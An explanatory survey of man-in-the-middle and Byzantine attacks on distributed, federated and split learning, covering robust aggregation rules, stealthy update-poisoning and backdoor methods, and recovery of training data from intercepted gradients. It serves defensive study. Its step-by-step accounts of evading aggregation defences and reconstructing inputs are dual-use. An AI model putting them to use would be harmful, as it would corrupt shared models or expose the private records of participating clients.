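# Man-in-the-middle attacks on distributed machine learning and split learning: attack classes and defences

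## What machines exchange during shared training, and who can intercept it

In distributed machine learning, several machines train one model by exchanging intermediate results over a network. Companies use it when a model or its training data is too large for a single machine. Hospitals, banks and phone makers use it to build a common model without pooling their records. To train a neural network, a machine repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error with a loss function L, computes the gradient (how L changes as each parameter changes) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce L. Machines that split this work must exchange intermediate results, often thousands of times in one training run, and every message crosses cables, switches, routers or radio links that somebody else may control.

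A man-in-the-middle attack starts from such a position. The attacker, called a *channel attacker*, controls part of the network path between the participants but none of their machines. An *endpoint attacker* is a participant, such as a server or a client, that misbehaves. Most published experiments on shared training use endpoint attackers. How well their results apply to channel attackers depends on what the machines send over the network and what each one keeps local.

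### Four ways of sharing the work

In *data-parallel training*, every machine, or worker, holds a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes one round of training with a central *parameter server*. The server sends the current parameters to all workers. Each worker trains on its slice and returns the result, and the server combines the results, normally by averaging, before starting the next round.

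The *all-reduce* version has no server. In its common ring form, the workers pass pieces of their gradients around a circle, each adding its own contribution, until every worker holds the total. An attacker who taps one link therefore captures mostly partial sums. An attacker who taps the links into and out of the same worker can recover that worker's own gradient by subtracting what went in from what came out.

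*Federated learning* also uses a central server, with full copies of the model on the clients. Clients keep their own data, which may differ considerably from one client to another, and the server usually selects only some of them for each round.

In *split learning*, which Gupta and Raskar proposed in 2018, the client holds the first layers of the network, f, and the server holds the rest, s. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants. In the vanilla form, the server finishes the computation and calculates the loss. In the U-shaped form, the client also keeps the last layers, so the labels can stay with the client. SplitFed lets many clients train in parallel and averages their copies of f, as in federated learning.

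*Pipeline parallelism* splits a model into consecutive stages on different machines, usually because no single machine can hold it. Shabbir and colleagues describe a similar method, multi-hop split learning, in which each party in a chain computes one segment and passes the result on. They say it is one of the least studied variants, so there is little security research on chains of stages.

| Arrangement | Direction | Content |
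|---|---|---|
| Parameter server | server to workers | current parameters |
| | worker to server | gradient, or locally trained parameters |
| All-reduce | worker to worker | partial sums of gradients, then totals |
| Federated learning | server to clients | global model |
| | client to server | locally trained model, or its difference from the global one |
| Vanilla split learning | client to server | activations z = f(x), and the labels if the server lacks them |
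| | server to client | returned gradient dL/dz |
| U-shaped split learning | client to server | z; later the gradient of L with respect to s(z) |
| | server to client | s(z); later dL/dz |
| SplitFed | both | the split-learning messages, plus copies of f to average and the averaged f |
| Pipeline parallelism | stage to next stage | activations |
| | stage to previous stage | gradient with respect to those activations |

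### A federated round and a split-learning step

At the start of a federated round, the server picks some clients and sends them the global model w. Each client runs several gradient-descent steps on its own data to get an updated model w′. It returns either w′ or the difference w′ − w, and the server averages what it receives to compute the next global model.

*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts only the traffic from one client to the server and tries to estimate that client's model. If the client sends its updated model w′, the attacker needs only one capture. If the client sends the difference w′ − w, the attacker still has to work out w. An attacker who intercepts traffic in both directions can recover w′ in either case, because the server sends w over the same link at the start of the round.

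If a client trains for a single step, the change in its weights equals the gradient times minus the learning rate, so anyone who knows the learning rate can recover the gradient exactly from that change. After many steps, the change combines gradients computed at different weights, and the attacker has to guess those intermediate weights.

One step of vanilla split learning goes like this:

1. The client runs a batch of inputs x through its layers and obtains the activations z = f(x).
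2. It sends z to the server, with the labels y if the server does not already hold them.
3. The server computes the prediction s(z) and the loss L, then works backwards through s to find how L changes with its own parameters and with z.
4. The server updates s and sends dL/dz to the client.
5. The client multiplies dL/dz by the derivative of z with respect to the parameters of f. By the chain rule this gives the gradient for f, and the client updates f with it.

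In step 5 the client uses a gradient it cannot check. It holds neither s nor, in the vanilla form, the loss, so it cannot tell a real gradient from any other array of the right shape. A federated client can check more, because it receives a complete model and can at least test it on its own data. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the training process among split learning's main weaknesses.

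What an eavesdropper can intercept depends on the variant of split learning. In the U-shaped variant, clients don't send labels, though the gradients still carry traces of them. In SplitFed, an eavesdropper who intercepts the averaging traffic obtains the client-side model f, which a lone client in vanilla split learning never sends. f is also exposed when several clients take turns training one model, because they have to pass it to each other.

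### What someone on the path can do

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the threat model that designers of internet protocols use. It assumes that the machines at both ends have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them. When the channel carries training traffic, that control gives the attacker four abilities.

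- **Reading.** A passive attacker, or eavesdropper, only records traffic. Sharing a wireless network with the victim, or controlling one machine along the route, can be enough. Since federated messages are usually models or gradients, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) points out, an eavesdropper can go on to run inference or inversion attacks on whatever travels in plaintext or under weak encryption.
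- **Altering or forging.** An active attacker changes messages or invents them. Replay belongs here too: the attacker records a message and sends it again later, without needing to understand it.
- **Dropping or delaying.** This works on encrypted messages as well. If the server waits for every worker, one missing message stalls the round. If it does not wait, the attacker can influence whose data count. On a radio link jamming has a similar effect, and *Securing Federated Learning* (2021) notes that it can lower the model's accuracy or interrupt transmission altogether.
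- **Observing sizes and times.** Good encryption still leaves these visible. A batch of 64 examples at a cut layer 1,024 numbers wide, at four bytes a number, makes a message of 262,144 bytes plus some overhead, so the length alone is a clue to where the network is cut.

Strictly defined, a man in the middle poses as the server to the client and as the client to the server. Rescorla and Korver class this as a separate attack because it targets the parties' identities. An integrity check does not protect a client that has unknowingly agreed its keys with the attacker. They add that authenticating one side is enough to keep the attacker out of legitimate connections, but an outsider can still open a new connection and pose as the unauthenticated side. In federated learning with only a server certificate, that outsider could enrol as an extra client and become an endpoint attacker.

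The federated-learning literature uses the term "man-in-the-middle" loosely. In *A Federated Deep Learning Framework for Privacy Preservation and Communication Efficiency* (2020), it means a passive attacker who only sniffs the traffic between master and workers. In *Securing Federated Learning*, it means someone who impersonates the server or a device and fakes model transmissions. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classes man-in-the-middle attacks, the injection of malicious gradients and break-ins on clients' own devices as eavesdropping, while *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists channel attacks, man-in-the-middle attacks and eavesdropping separately. Because the label doesn't reliably show whether the attacker can write to the channel, readers have to check each threat model.

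### Which endpoint attacks carry over

On an unprotected link, a passive channel attacker can read whatever the receiver is sent, but not the receiver's private state. Private state is anything a machine never transmits, such as the server's layers s, a client's raw data or a decryption key. An active channel attacker can also send anything that the sender it impersonates could send.

The rule applies to each connection separately. Someone who taps one client's connection stands in for the server only towards that client, so an attack that depends on comparing all the clients requires tapping every client's connection.

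For spying on one chosen participant, tapping a network link can be more useful than joining the training. A client sees only the aggregated model and so has trouble tracing information to a particular participant, as *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) observes. An eavesdropper on another client's uplink gets that client's update by itself and knows who sent it. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason for concentrating on endpoints, which is that insider attacks are generally stronger because being inside strictly adds to what the attacker can do. This is right about the server, which receives everything an eavesdropper on its links would and also has its own state, but it is less convincing about clients.

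Baruch and colleagues explicitly support the active half of the rule. Their malicious worker may be a machine the attacker controls, or an honest machine whose communication with the server the attacker controls, "for example by *Man In The Middle* attack". The attacker inserts the harmful values after local training and before the server combines the results, which is when updates cross the network. The attacker also doesn't need to see the other workers' data, because the corrupted workers' updates are enough to estimate what a normal update looks like. Someone intercepting traffic could make the same estimate from the links they control.

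| Endpoint attack | Carries over? | Needed besides the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Server reconstructs a client's data from its update | Yes, by reading both directions | learning rate, batch size and number of local steps, known or guessed |
| Server recovers x from z | Yes, by reading | usually data resembling the client's, sometimes the design of f; methods that rely on s need a substitute for it |
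| Client infers the server's labels from dL/dz | Yes, by reading | the number of classes, sometimes a few labelled examples |
| Server steers f with forged gradients | Yes, by altering | data resembling the client's, and networks of the attacker's own to compute the forgery |
| Worker submits harmful updates | Yes, by altering | an estimate of normal updates, taken from the tapped links |
| Client poisons its own training data | Only in effect | data and computing power to produce the update that poisoned training would have given |
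| Server writes a backdoor directly into s | No | the change happens inside the server, and no message carries it |

### Four protective tools

*Authenticated encryption* hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, uses it. According to the current standard, the RFC Editor's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, secrecy and integrity should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network, although the attacker can still see the length of the data unless the endpoints pad it. TLS protects only against attackers on the channel. The server still decrypts everything and, according to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), then knows more than any client.

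The protection also depends on each side having the right key for the other. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that an attacker who gets both parties to accept a substituted key bypasses the encryption between them, and cites a compromised certificate authority that issued a certificate for Google, which let Iran spy on traffic to Google. In *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024), however, messages generally travel unencrypted after an initial set-up, because an iterative algorithm uses its channels repeatedly and encrypting every message would add a high overhead.

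*Secure aggregation* is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the simplest version, two clients agree on a random mask r, one sends its update plus r, the other sends its update minus r, and the masks cancel when the server adds the two. The protocol mainly protects against a curious server. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) also considers an external eavesdropper and a server that colludes with some clients. Masks alone do not stop an attacker from altering updates, because adding a number to a masked update adds the same number to the sum. Shabbir and colleagues say that secure aggregation would need substantial changes to work in split learning. One obstacle is that the server has to run s on each client's z, which it cannot do with a sum.

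*Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on data without decrypting it. If E encrypts and D decrypts, then D(E(a) ∘ E(b)) = a ∘ b for a supported operation ∘ such as addition. This hides updates from eavesdroppers and from a server that does the arithmetic without the decryption key. Homomorphic encryption alone does not detect tampering, because the same property lets an attacker who holds the public key encrypt a chosen number and add it to an intercepted update. The result decrypts cleanly to the altered value. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends TLS or fully homomorphic encryption against interception, but the two are interchangeable only against a passive attacker. Rescorla and Korver's general advice to always use message authentication with encryption is especially important here.

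*Differential privacy* adds calibrated noise to limit how much any one record can change what a system releases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs, Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy and usually a less accurate model. The guarantee applies to everyone who sees the noisy output, including an eavesdropper on the channel if the client adds the noise before sending. If the server adds it after averaging, an eavesdropper on the uplink reads the update without any noise. Differential privacy also does not detect whether a message has been changed in transit.

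### How two surveys of split learning classify the attacker

Two 2025 surveys of attacks on split learning define the attacker by its role in the protocol. Shabbir and colleagues classify attackers as semi-honest servers, malicious servers, semi-honest clients or malicious clients. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The researchers find that the field relies heavily on the assumption that attackers are semi-honest, which they think understates the real risk, and they call for tests against malicious and colluding parties. Their categories don't include an outsider on the network. However, they identify the cut layer, where the parties exchange z and dL/dz, as a recurring attack surface, and the network carries those messages.

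In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, Khan and Michalas (2025) first classify attackers by behaviour. Passive attackers observe the exchange without changing it, while active attackers interfere with training, either as malicious clients that manipulate the intermediate outputs or as compromised servers that change model parameters or labels. Some of the paper's wording could also describe a third party, such as an adversary who "intercepts and analyzes intermediate outputs", but its comparison of nearly thirty attacks has columns only for client and server.

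That comparison is still the more useful of the two for judging which attacks carry over to an eavesdropper. Khan and Michalas record whether each attack needs the client model's architecture or weights, or auxiliary features or labels, and whether it works during or after training. An eavesdropper can carry out an attack that needs only some similar data, but not one that needs the client's weights, unless those weights also cross the network, as they do in SplitFed.

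The two surveys do not always agree on who the attacker is. For ExPLoit, a method of inferring labels from gradients, Shabbir and colleagues describe the attacker as a server, while Khan and Michalas list it as a client. For UnSplit, which reconstructs inputs and labels, Shabbir and colleagues name a semi-honest server, while Khan and Michalas do not specify the attacker's role. An attacker on the channel between the two machines would record the same z and dL/dz in either case, so the disagreement matters less to them than what else the method requires.

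Their lists of defences have the same gap, with no category for encrypting and authenticating the link. Both cover noise, computation on encrypted data and changes to the model or the protocol, and Shabbir and colleagues add monitoring for abnormal gradients and weights. Omitting link protection is reasonable when the adversary is the server, which would hold the keys anyway, but it means that neither survey compares its high-overhead defences with the lower-overhead one that would shut out an eavesdropper. Dropped and delayed messages also get little attention, and Shabbir and colleagues found availability underexplored in the work they reviewed.

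## From 2017: altering gradients in transit, and averaging rules that resist it

When a server averages the updates of many workers, an attacker who alters one update can change the model that every worker receives in the next round. Suppose five workers each send an update for the same parameter. Four arrive intact as 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, but an attacker changes the fifth to −50 in transit. The mean is then −9.2, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, by about nine times the correct amount. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is still 1.0.

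The attacker can also choose the value of the average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious worker can make any weighted average equal any vector U, as long as every weight is non-zero. For a plain average of n updates, the worker sends n·U minus the sum of the other updates. To bring the mean in the example to −1.0, it would send 5 × (−1.0) − 4.0 = −9.0. The proof assumes that the worker knows everyone's updates. A channel attacker on one link would have to estimate the other four to set the average precisely, but could wreck the model without those estimates by sending any huge number.

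A *Byzantine worker* is a participant whose messages may be arbitrarily wrong, whether through a fault or malice. *Robust aggregation* means combining updates with a rule that prevents a minority of bad updates from moving the result far.

### Four robust rules

Let n be the number of workers and f the number of bad ones that the server wants to withstand.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of the n reported values for each parameter. The *trimmed mean* discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −50 and 1.1 from the example and returns 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules. If a share α of the workers is bad and each worker holds k examples, the trimmed mean has an error of order α/√k + 1/√(kn), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no rule can do better in general. Some error proportional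 to α therefore remains even when the rule works as intended.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one complete update:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get a score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

The score leaves out the largest distances because malicious workers can collude. If it counted every distance, one worker could send an extreme vector that shifts the centre of all the updates, and another could send that centre and have it selected. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

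*Bulyan* addresses a weakness in rules that compare whole vectors, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). In a model with a million parameters, two honest updates that differ by 0.01 in every parameter are 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 apart. A malicious update that differs from an honest one by 10 in a single parameter, and matches it in all the others, is also 10 away. With 18 malicious workers out of 39, this attack cut the accuracy of a model trained with Krum by 33% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 27 malicious workers out of 57 attacked for only 50 passes through the data, and the model did not recover in the next 950.

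Bulyan therefore checks whole vectors first, then individual parameters. The server runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, moving the selected update into a separate set each time, until the set holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the set and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With 9 malicious workers out of 39, a model trained with Bulyan reached the same accuracy as one trained by averaging only the honest updates.

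| Rule | Condition | Bad workers tolerated out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none may be bad | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 25 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 24 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 12 |

### A Little Is Enough

All four rules assume that a harmful update looks unusual. Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that a harmful update can look normal. Their attack uses corrupt workers, and they count intercepting a link as one way to obtain them. Honest updates differ because each worker trains on different examples. If the updates' values for parameter j have mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j across the workers, the attacker sets that value to μ_j + zσ_j in every corrupted update, with z small enough to stay within the normal spread.

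The attacker wants the largest z at which its value still becomes the median. With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs s = 26 − 24 = 2 honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than its own.
2. If the values follow a normal distribution, a share (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96 of them should lie below the chosen point.
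3. A table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. All 24 corrupted workers report μ_j + 1.75σ_j.

This slightly overstates how far the attacker can shift its values. Only the 26 honest values are spread out, and the attacker needs 2 of them to lie beyond its own, which gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a z of about 1.43. Baruch and colleagues used a z of at most 1.5 in their experiments to allow for errors in estimating the mean and the spread.

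The experiments had 51 workers, about a fifth to a quarter of them corrupted. For 12 of 51, the formula gives a z of only about 0.6 against the trimmed mean. Bulyan is more exposed, because its first step can shrink the pool to 27 updates that still include all 12 bad ones, which raises z to about 1.45. The attack did serious damage to every rule all the same. On CIFAR-10, where the model reached 59.6% accuracy without interference, the results were:

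| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy from sabotage (20% corrupted, z = 1) | Accuracy on normal images with a backdoor (24% corrupted, z = 0.2) | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The backdoor made the model assign any image with a bright square in its upper-left corner to one chosen class. After each round, the attacker trained a copy of the model on such images, with a penalty for deviating from the honest mean, and then clipped every parameter to within zσ_j of that mean. On MNIST, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time against all three robust rules and lowered normal accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the NeurIPS version of the work, Baruch and colleagues added CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where the backdoor did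 reduce accuracy.

Plain averaging held up best because it diluted the shift. If 24% of the workers' updates move by 1.5σ, the average moves by only 0.36σ. Krum did worst because it uses a single update unchanged, and it tends to select a corrupted one because those lie close to the mean and to each other. Even with 5% of the workers corrupted, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%. That makes Krum an attractive target for an attacker on the network, who needs to tap only a few links to estimate the spread and get only one altered update selected. Returning to plain averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker could then use one link to send the −50.

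The sabotage takes little computation, so an attacker on the network path could do it between receiving the updates and forwarding them. The attacker would have to hold back the first few updates until it had seen enough of the others, or reuse estimates from the previous round. The backdoor attack is harder to carry out in transit, because the attacker needs training images and time for extra training in every round.

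### Turning the update backwards

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that the existing proofs limited the distance between the combined update and the true gradient g, but not the update's direction. For the loss to fall, the inner product of the update and g must be positive. Near the end of training, g shrinks towards zero while the workers' gradients still differ, so the update can be close to g and still point the opposite way.

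Their attack replaces f of the gradients with −ε times the average of the honest ones. A large ε works against the median. If the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the bad ones are −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, while the honest mean is 0.1. A small ε works against Krum, which picks the update with the lowest score. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three bad ones all send −0.1. Each update's score is then the sum of its four smallest squared distances to other updates. A bad update scores 0.0244, since two of its neighbours are identical to it, and the best honest update scores 0.0304. Krum therefore picks −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

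On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, Xie and colleagues replaced 12 gradients in each step when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. The median failed for every positive ε they tried. Krum failed at ε values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10. Their attacker is a group of colluding workers that can see everyone's gradients, but the experiment replaced a new random selection of correct gradients in every step, as an attacker on the links would. Such an attacker could estimate the honest average by averaging the gradients it intercepted, at least where all the workers draw on similar data.

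*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both 2019 attacks with one formula, in which every bad worker sends the estimated true gradient plus ζ times an attack vector. In *A Little Is Enough*, the vector is the negative of each parameter's standard deviation, and in *Fall of Empires*, it is the negative of the estimated gradient.

### What later defences changed

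The rules broken in these results used only the current round's updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any such rule leaves an error that further training does not remove. A shift too small to notice in one round can point the same way for the next thousand, and a rule with no record of earlier rounds cannot detect that it keeps coming from the same workers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) measured the shifts of *A Little Is Enough* and confirmed that they stay aligned from round to round, which gives the attack much of its strength.

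Karimireddy and colleagues proposed two remedies. With *worker momentum*, each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)g_t, instead of the latest gradient alone. This partly cancels the random differences between honest workers but leaves a constant malicious shift in place. If the noise is independent from step to step, β = 0.9 cuts its standard deviation to about 23% of the original, so a malicious shift must be correspondingly smaller to pass as noise. *Centred clipping* takes any update that lies too far from a reference point, such as the previous combined update, and moves it closer to that point before averaging. They proved that momentum with a suitable robust rule converges despite a limited share of bad workers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* later presented a new attack on centred clipping, and in the experiments in *Adaptive Gradient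 Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the attacker searches at every step for the most damaging strength of both 2019 attacks.

The guarantees for the older rules have also become more precise. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified Krum tolerates any f below n/2, with a squared error of at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the variance among the honest updates. With 51 workers, that factor is about 8.7 if 12 are bad and 156 if 25 are, so the guarantee may be very weak when nearly half the workers are bad. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a modified version.

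Robust averaging rules can harm a model even when there is no attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. The median and Krum treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers, and the model learned only the two most common digits. Federated clients often have data this uneven, and gradients from an honest hospital with unusual data can look much like gradients altered in transit.

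### Two tests with the attacker on the network

Two papers from 2026 explicitly put the attacker on the path between the clients and the server.

*Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on small devices that overheat easily. Each client trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights, and sends the changes to the server. A network attacker intercepts an honest update Δ and forwards Δ + z, where z is random noise on the scale of the update's standard deviation. The server's filter, TERRA, rejects unusually large updates and those that point away from the recent direction of training, then clips extreme values in the remaining updates and averages them.

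The test used two Jetson Orin Nano boards as clients, a laptop as the server and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. After 200 rounds, Shrestha and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | No attack | Noise added in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23.28% | 0.00% |
| Thermo-FL without TERRA | not tested | 0.00% |
| Thermo-FL | 24.64% | 18.65% |

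Plain averaging collapsed, which shows that an attacker on the link can ruin training without knowing anything about it. The evidence for the filter is weaker, because its size test cannot work as intended with only two clients. The test rejects an update whose size exceeds the median by more than a set multiple (2.5 in the paper's simulations) of the typical deviation from that median. With two updates, the median is the same as the mean, so both sizes deviate from it by exactly one typical deviation and neither update can fail. The direction test and the clipping must have provided the protection.

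Random noise is also a weaker attack than a shift that points the same way every round. Shrestha and colleagues compared TERRA with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan only in a simulation with 80 clients, where the attackers were malicious clients rather than someone altering updates in transit. When a fifth of the clients reversed and enlarged their updates, TERRA scored below Multi-Krum on GSM8K (31.09% against 32.83%) but above it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (71.16% against 69.11%). Shrestha and colleagues say that TERRA does not replace cryptographic protection of the link.

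Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDrive-FL*, considered a stronger attacker, who records client updates and tries to replace them with manipulated ones. Six clients per round trained a model for 120 rounds to recognise ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting or drinking, from photographs. Their system adds differential-privacy noise during training, then homomorphically encrypts the largest components of each update. If the loss on a clean set of examples after a round is more than three standard deviations from its running mean, the server discards the round and keeps the old weights.

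| Method | No attack | Replacement in transit | Malicious clients (2 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Privacy noise only | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% |
| Selective encryption only | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% |
| SecureDrive-FL | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| Krum | 84.4% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Gül and colleagues credit the encryption with stopping the network attack. Their own threat model makes that doubtful, because it allows the attacker to encrypt a forged update under the server's public key. The server would then receive what a malicious client could send, and selective encryption without privacy noise fell to 14.0% against malicious clients. The attacker in the network test probably failed to forge valid encrypted updates, which would explain the 95.0% result. The paper does not test the loss check by itself, and it leaves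 decryption to the clients without explaining how the server evaluates weights it cannot read.

Under the network attack, the trimmed mean was 17 percentage points more accurate than SecureDrive-FL and took 373 seconds, compared with 9,638. But it uses no encryption, so it doesn't keep the updates secret, which is SecureDrive-FL's main purpose. Gül and colleagues do not say how many of the six links the attacker altered. It was probably very few, since the trimmed mean can withstand at most two bad updates out of six and Krum only one. Oddly, Krum did better under attack than without one, by more than the variation between repeated runs would explain.

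The three-sigma check tests only the combined update, so it cannot identify which link was altered. An attacker who crudely changes one update in every round could therefore make the server discard every worker's updates. A stealthier attacker could use small shifts like those in *A Little Is Enough*, which may keep the loss within its usual range.

### When a tapped link is equivalent to a Byzantine worker

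To the server, an update altered in transit looks the same as one sent by a dishonest worker. So if an attacker controls the links of only 10 of 51 workers, the guarantees for 10 Byzantine workers apply. This is a reasonable model of someone who controls one office's router or the wireless network that a few clients use. Such an attacker is weaker than the one assumed in most proofs, because it does not see the traffic of the other 41 workers.

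The attacker's position on the network can break this equivalence. All the updates go to the server, often through one switch or internet provider, and an attacker there can alter every update without compromising any workers. If three of the five values in the opening example become −50, the median is also −50. Rules that compare updates with each other can't tell which are honest once most have been altered. A test on clean data, like the loss check in SecureDrive-FL, might still show that something is wrong, but it can't recover the honest updates.

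An attacker near the server could also make slight changes to all the updates instead of large changes to a few. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (Wang and Tan, 2024) studies such an attacker, who may alter the updates of all m workers as long as the total size of the changes over T rounds stays within a limit C(T). For smooth convex losses, the expected gap between the algorithm's loss and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + C(T)/(m√T), so training still succeeds if C(T) grows more slowly than √T. However, the algorithm cannot withstand changes of unlimited size, and an attacker with free access to an unprotected link has no reason to stay within a limit.

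An attacker who alters only a minority of updates may still violate the assumptions behind the proofs. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot impersonate other workers or delay their messages. Blanchard and colleagues treat a missing update as a vector of zeros, so an attacker who drops messages adds to the number of bad workers. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same workers stay bad throughout. They prove that no algorithm, even one with memory, can converge to the optimum if a different group can be bad in each round. Xie and colleagues allow the group to change. A fixed group is a fair assumption when the workers themselves are dishonest, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants so that nobody can pose as someone else. But registration alone does not stop a channel attacker from altering one registered worker's message in one round and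 another's in the next.

The attacker can also alter the model that the server sends to a worker. The worker then computes its gradient correctly but at the wrong parameters, and returns it over an untouched link. The server can treat that worker as Byzantine, but an attacker who changes the model for most workers again exceeds what any of the rules can handle. In ring all-reduce, even one tampered link can do more damage than one Byzantine worker, because altering a single partial sum can replace the contributions of several workers. There is also no server that receives the separate updates and could take their median.

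Message authentication lets the receiver detect all of these alterations, however many links the attacker controls. If it also covers the sender's identity and the round number, it stops replays, and the attacker can only drop or delay messages. But a dishonest worker has a valid key and can authenticate a harmful update, so a system that does not trust its participants also needs robust aggregation.

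## From 2019: recovering training data from intercepted gradients

An attacker who only reads training traffic cannot damage the model, but may be able to work out the training data from that traffic, in the simplest case with a single division.

A neuron in a fully connected layer computes z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to w is dL/dz times x, and the gradient with respect to b is dL/dz. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x, so an eavesdropper who captures a weight gradient of (1.0, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5 can recover the input as (1.0/0.5, 1.5/0.5) = (2, 3). The eavesdropper needs only a neuron in the first layer with a non-zero bias gradient, not the model's weights or the label. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to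 a 2017 paper by Phong and colleagues.

Recovery is harder with batches, because a client normally sends the average gradient over many records. Suppose a second record, (4, 1), adds −0.3 to the same neuron's bias gradient. The two records together give a bias gradient of 0.2 and a weight gradient of (−0.2, 1.2). Averaging halves both, which doesn't change their ratio. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (−1, 6), which resembles neither record. Exact recovery therefore needs a neuron that responds to only one record in the batch. Such neurons occur in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values of z with zero. A neuron in these networks passes back no gradient for a record that sets its output to zero.

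### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a method that does not depend on such neurons. The attacker guesses the data, then improves the guess until it produces the captured gradient. If F is the model, W its current weights and ∇W the captured gradient, the attacker looks for an input x′ and a label y′ that minimise

‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², where ∇W′ = ∂L(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W.

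The search works as follows:

1. The attacker fills x′ and y′ with random numbers.
2. It runs x′ through the model and computes the gradient ∇W′, as a client would.
3. It measures the squared distance between ∇W′ and ∇W.
4. It works out how that distance changes with x′ and y′, and adjusts both to reduce it. The weights stay fixed.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two gradients match.

Step 4 takes the derivative of a gradient, so the model has to be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues adapted ResNet-56, an image classifier, by replacing ReLU with a smooth function and removing the strides, which make a network skip pixels. They recovered digits, faces and other small pictures almost pixel for pixel from a model with random, untrained weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also tested BERT, a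 language model, on three sentences from a conference website. After 30 iterations, the reconstructions matched the originals nearly word for word.

The label is often easier to find than the input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. The algorithm in *iDLG* (2020) finds the class whose last-layer gradient points the opposite way from all the others, then searches only for x′. It handles one record at a time.

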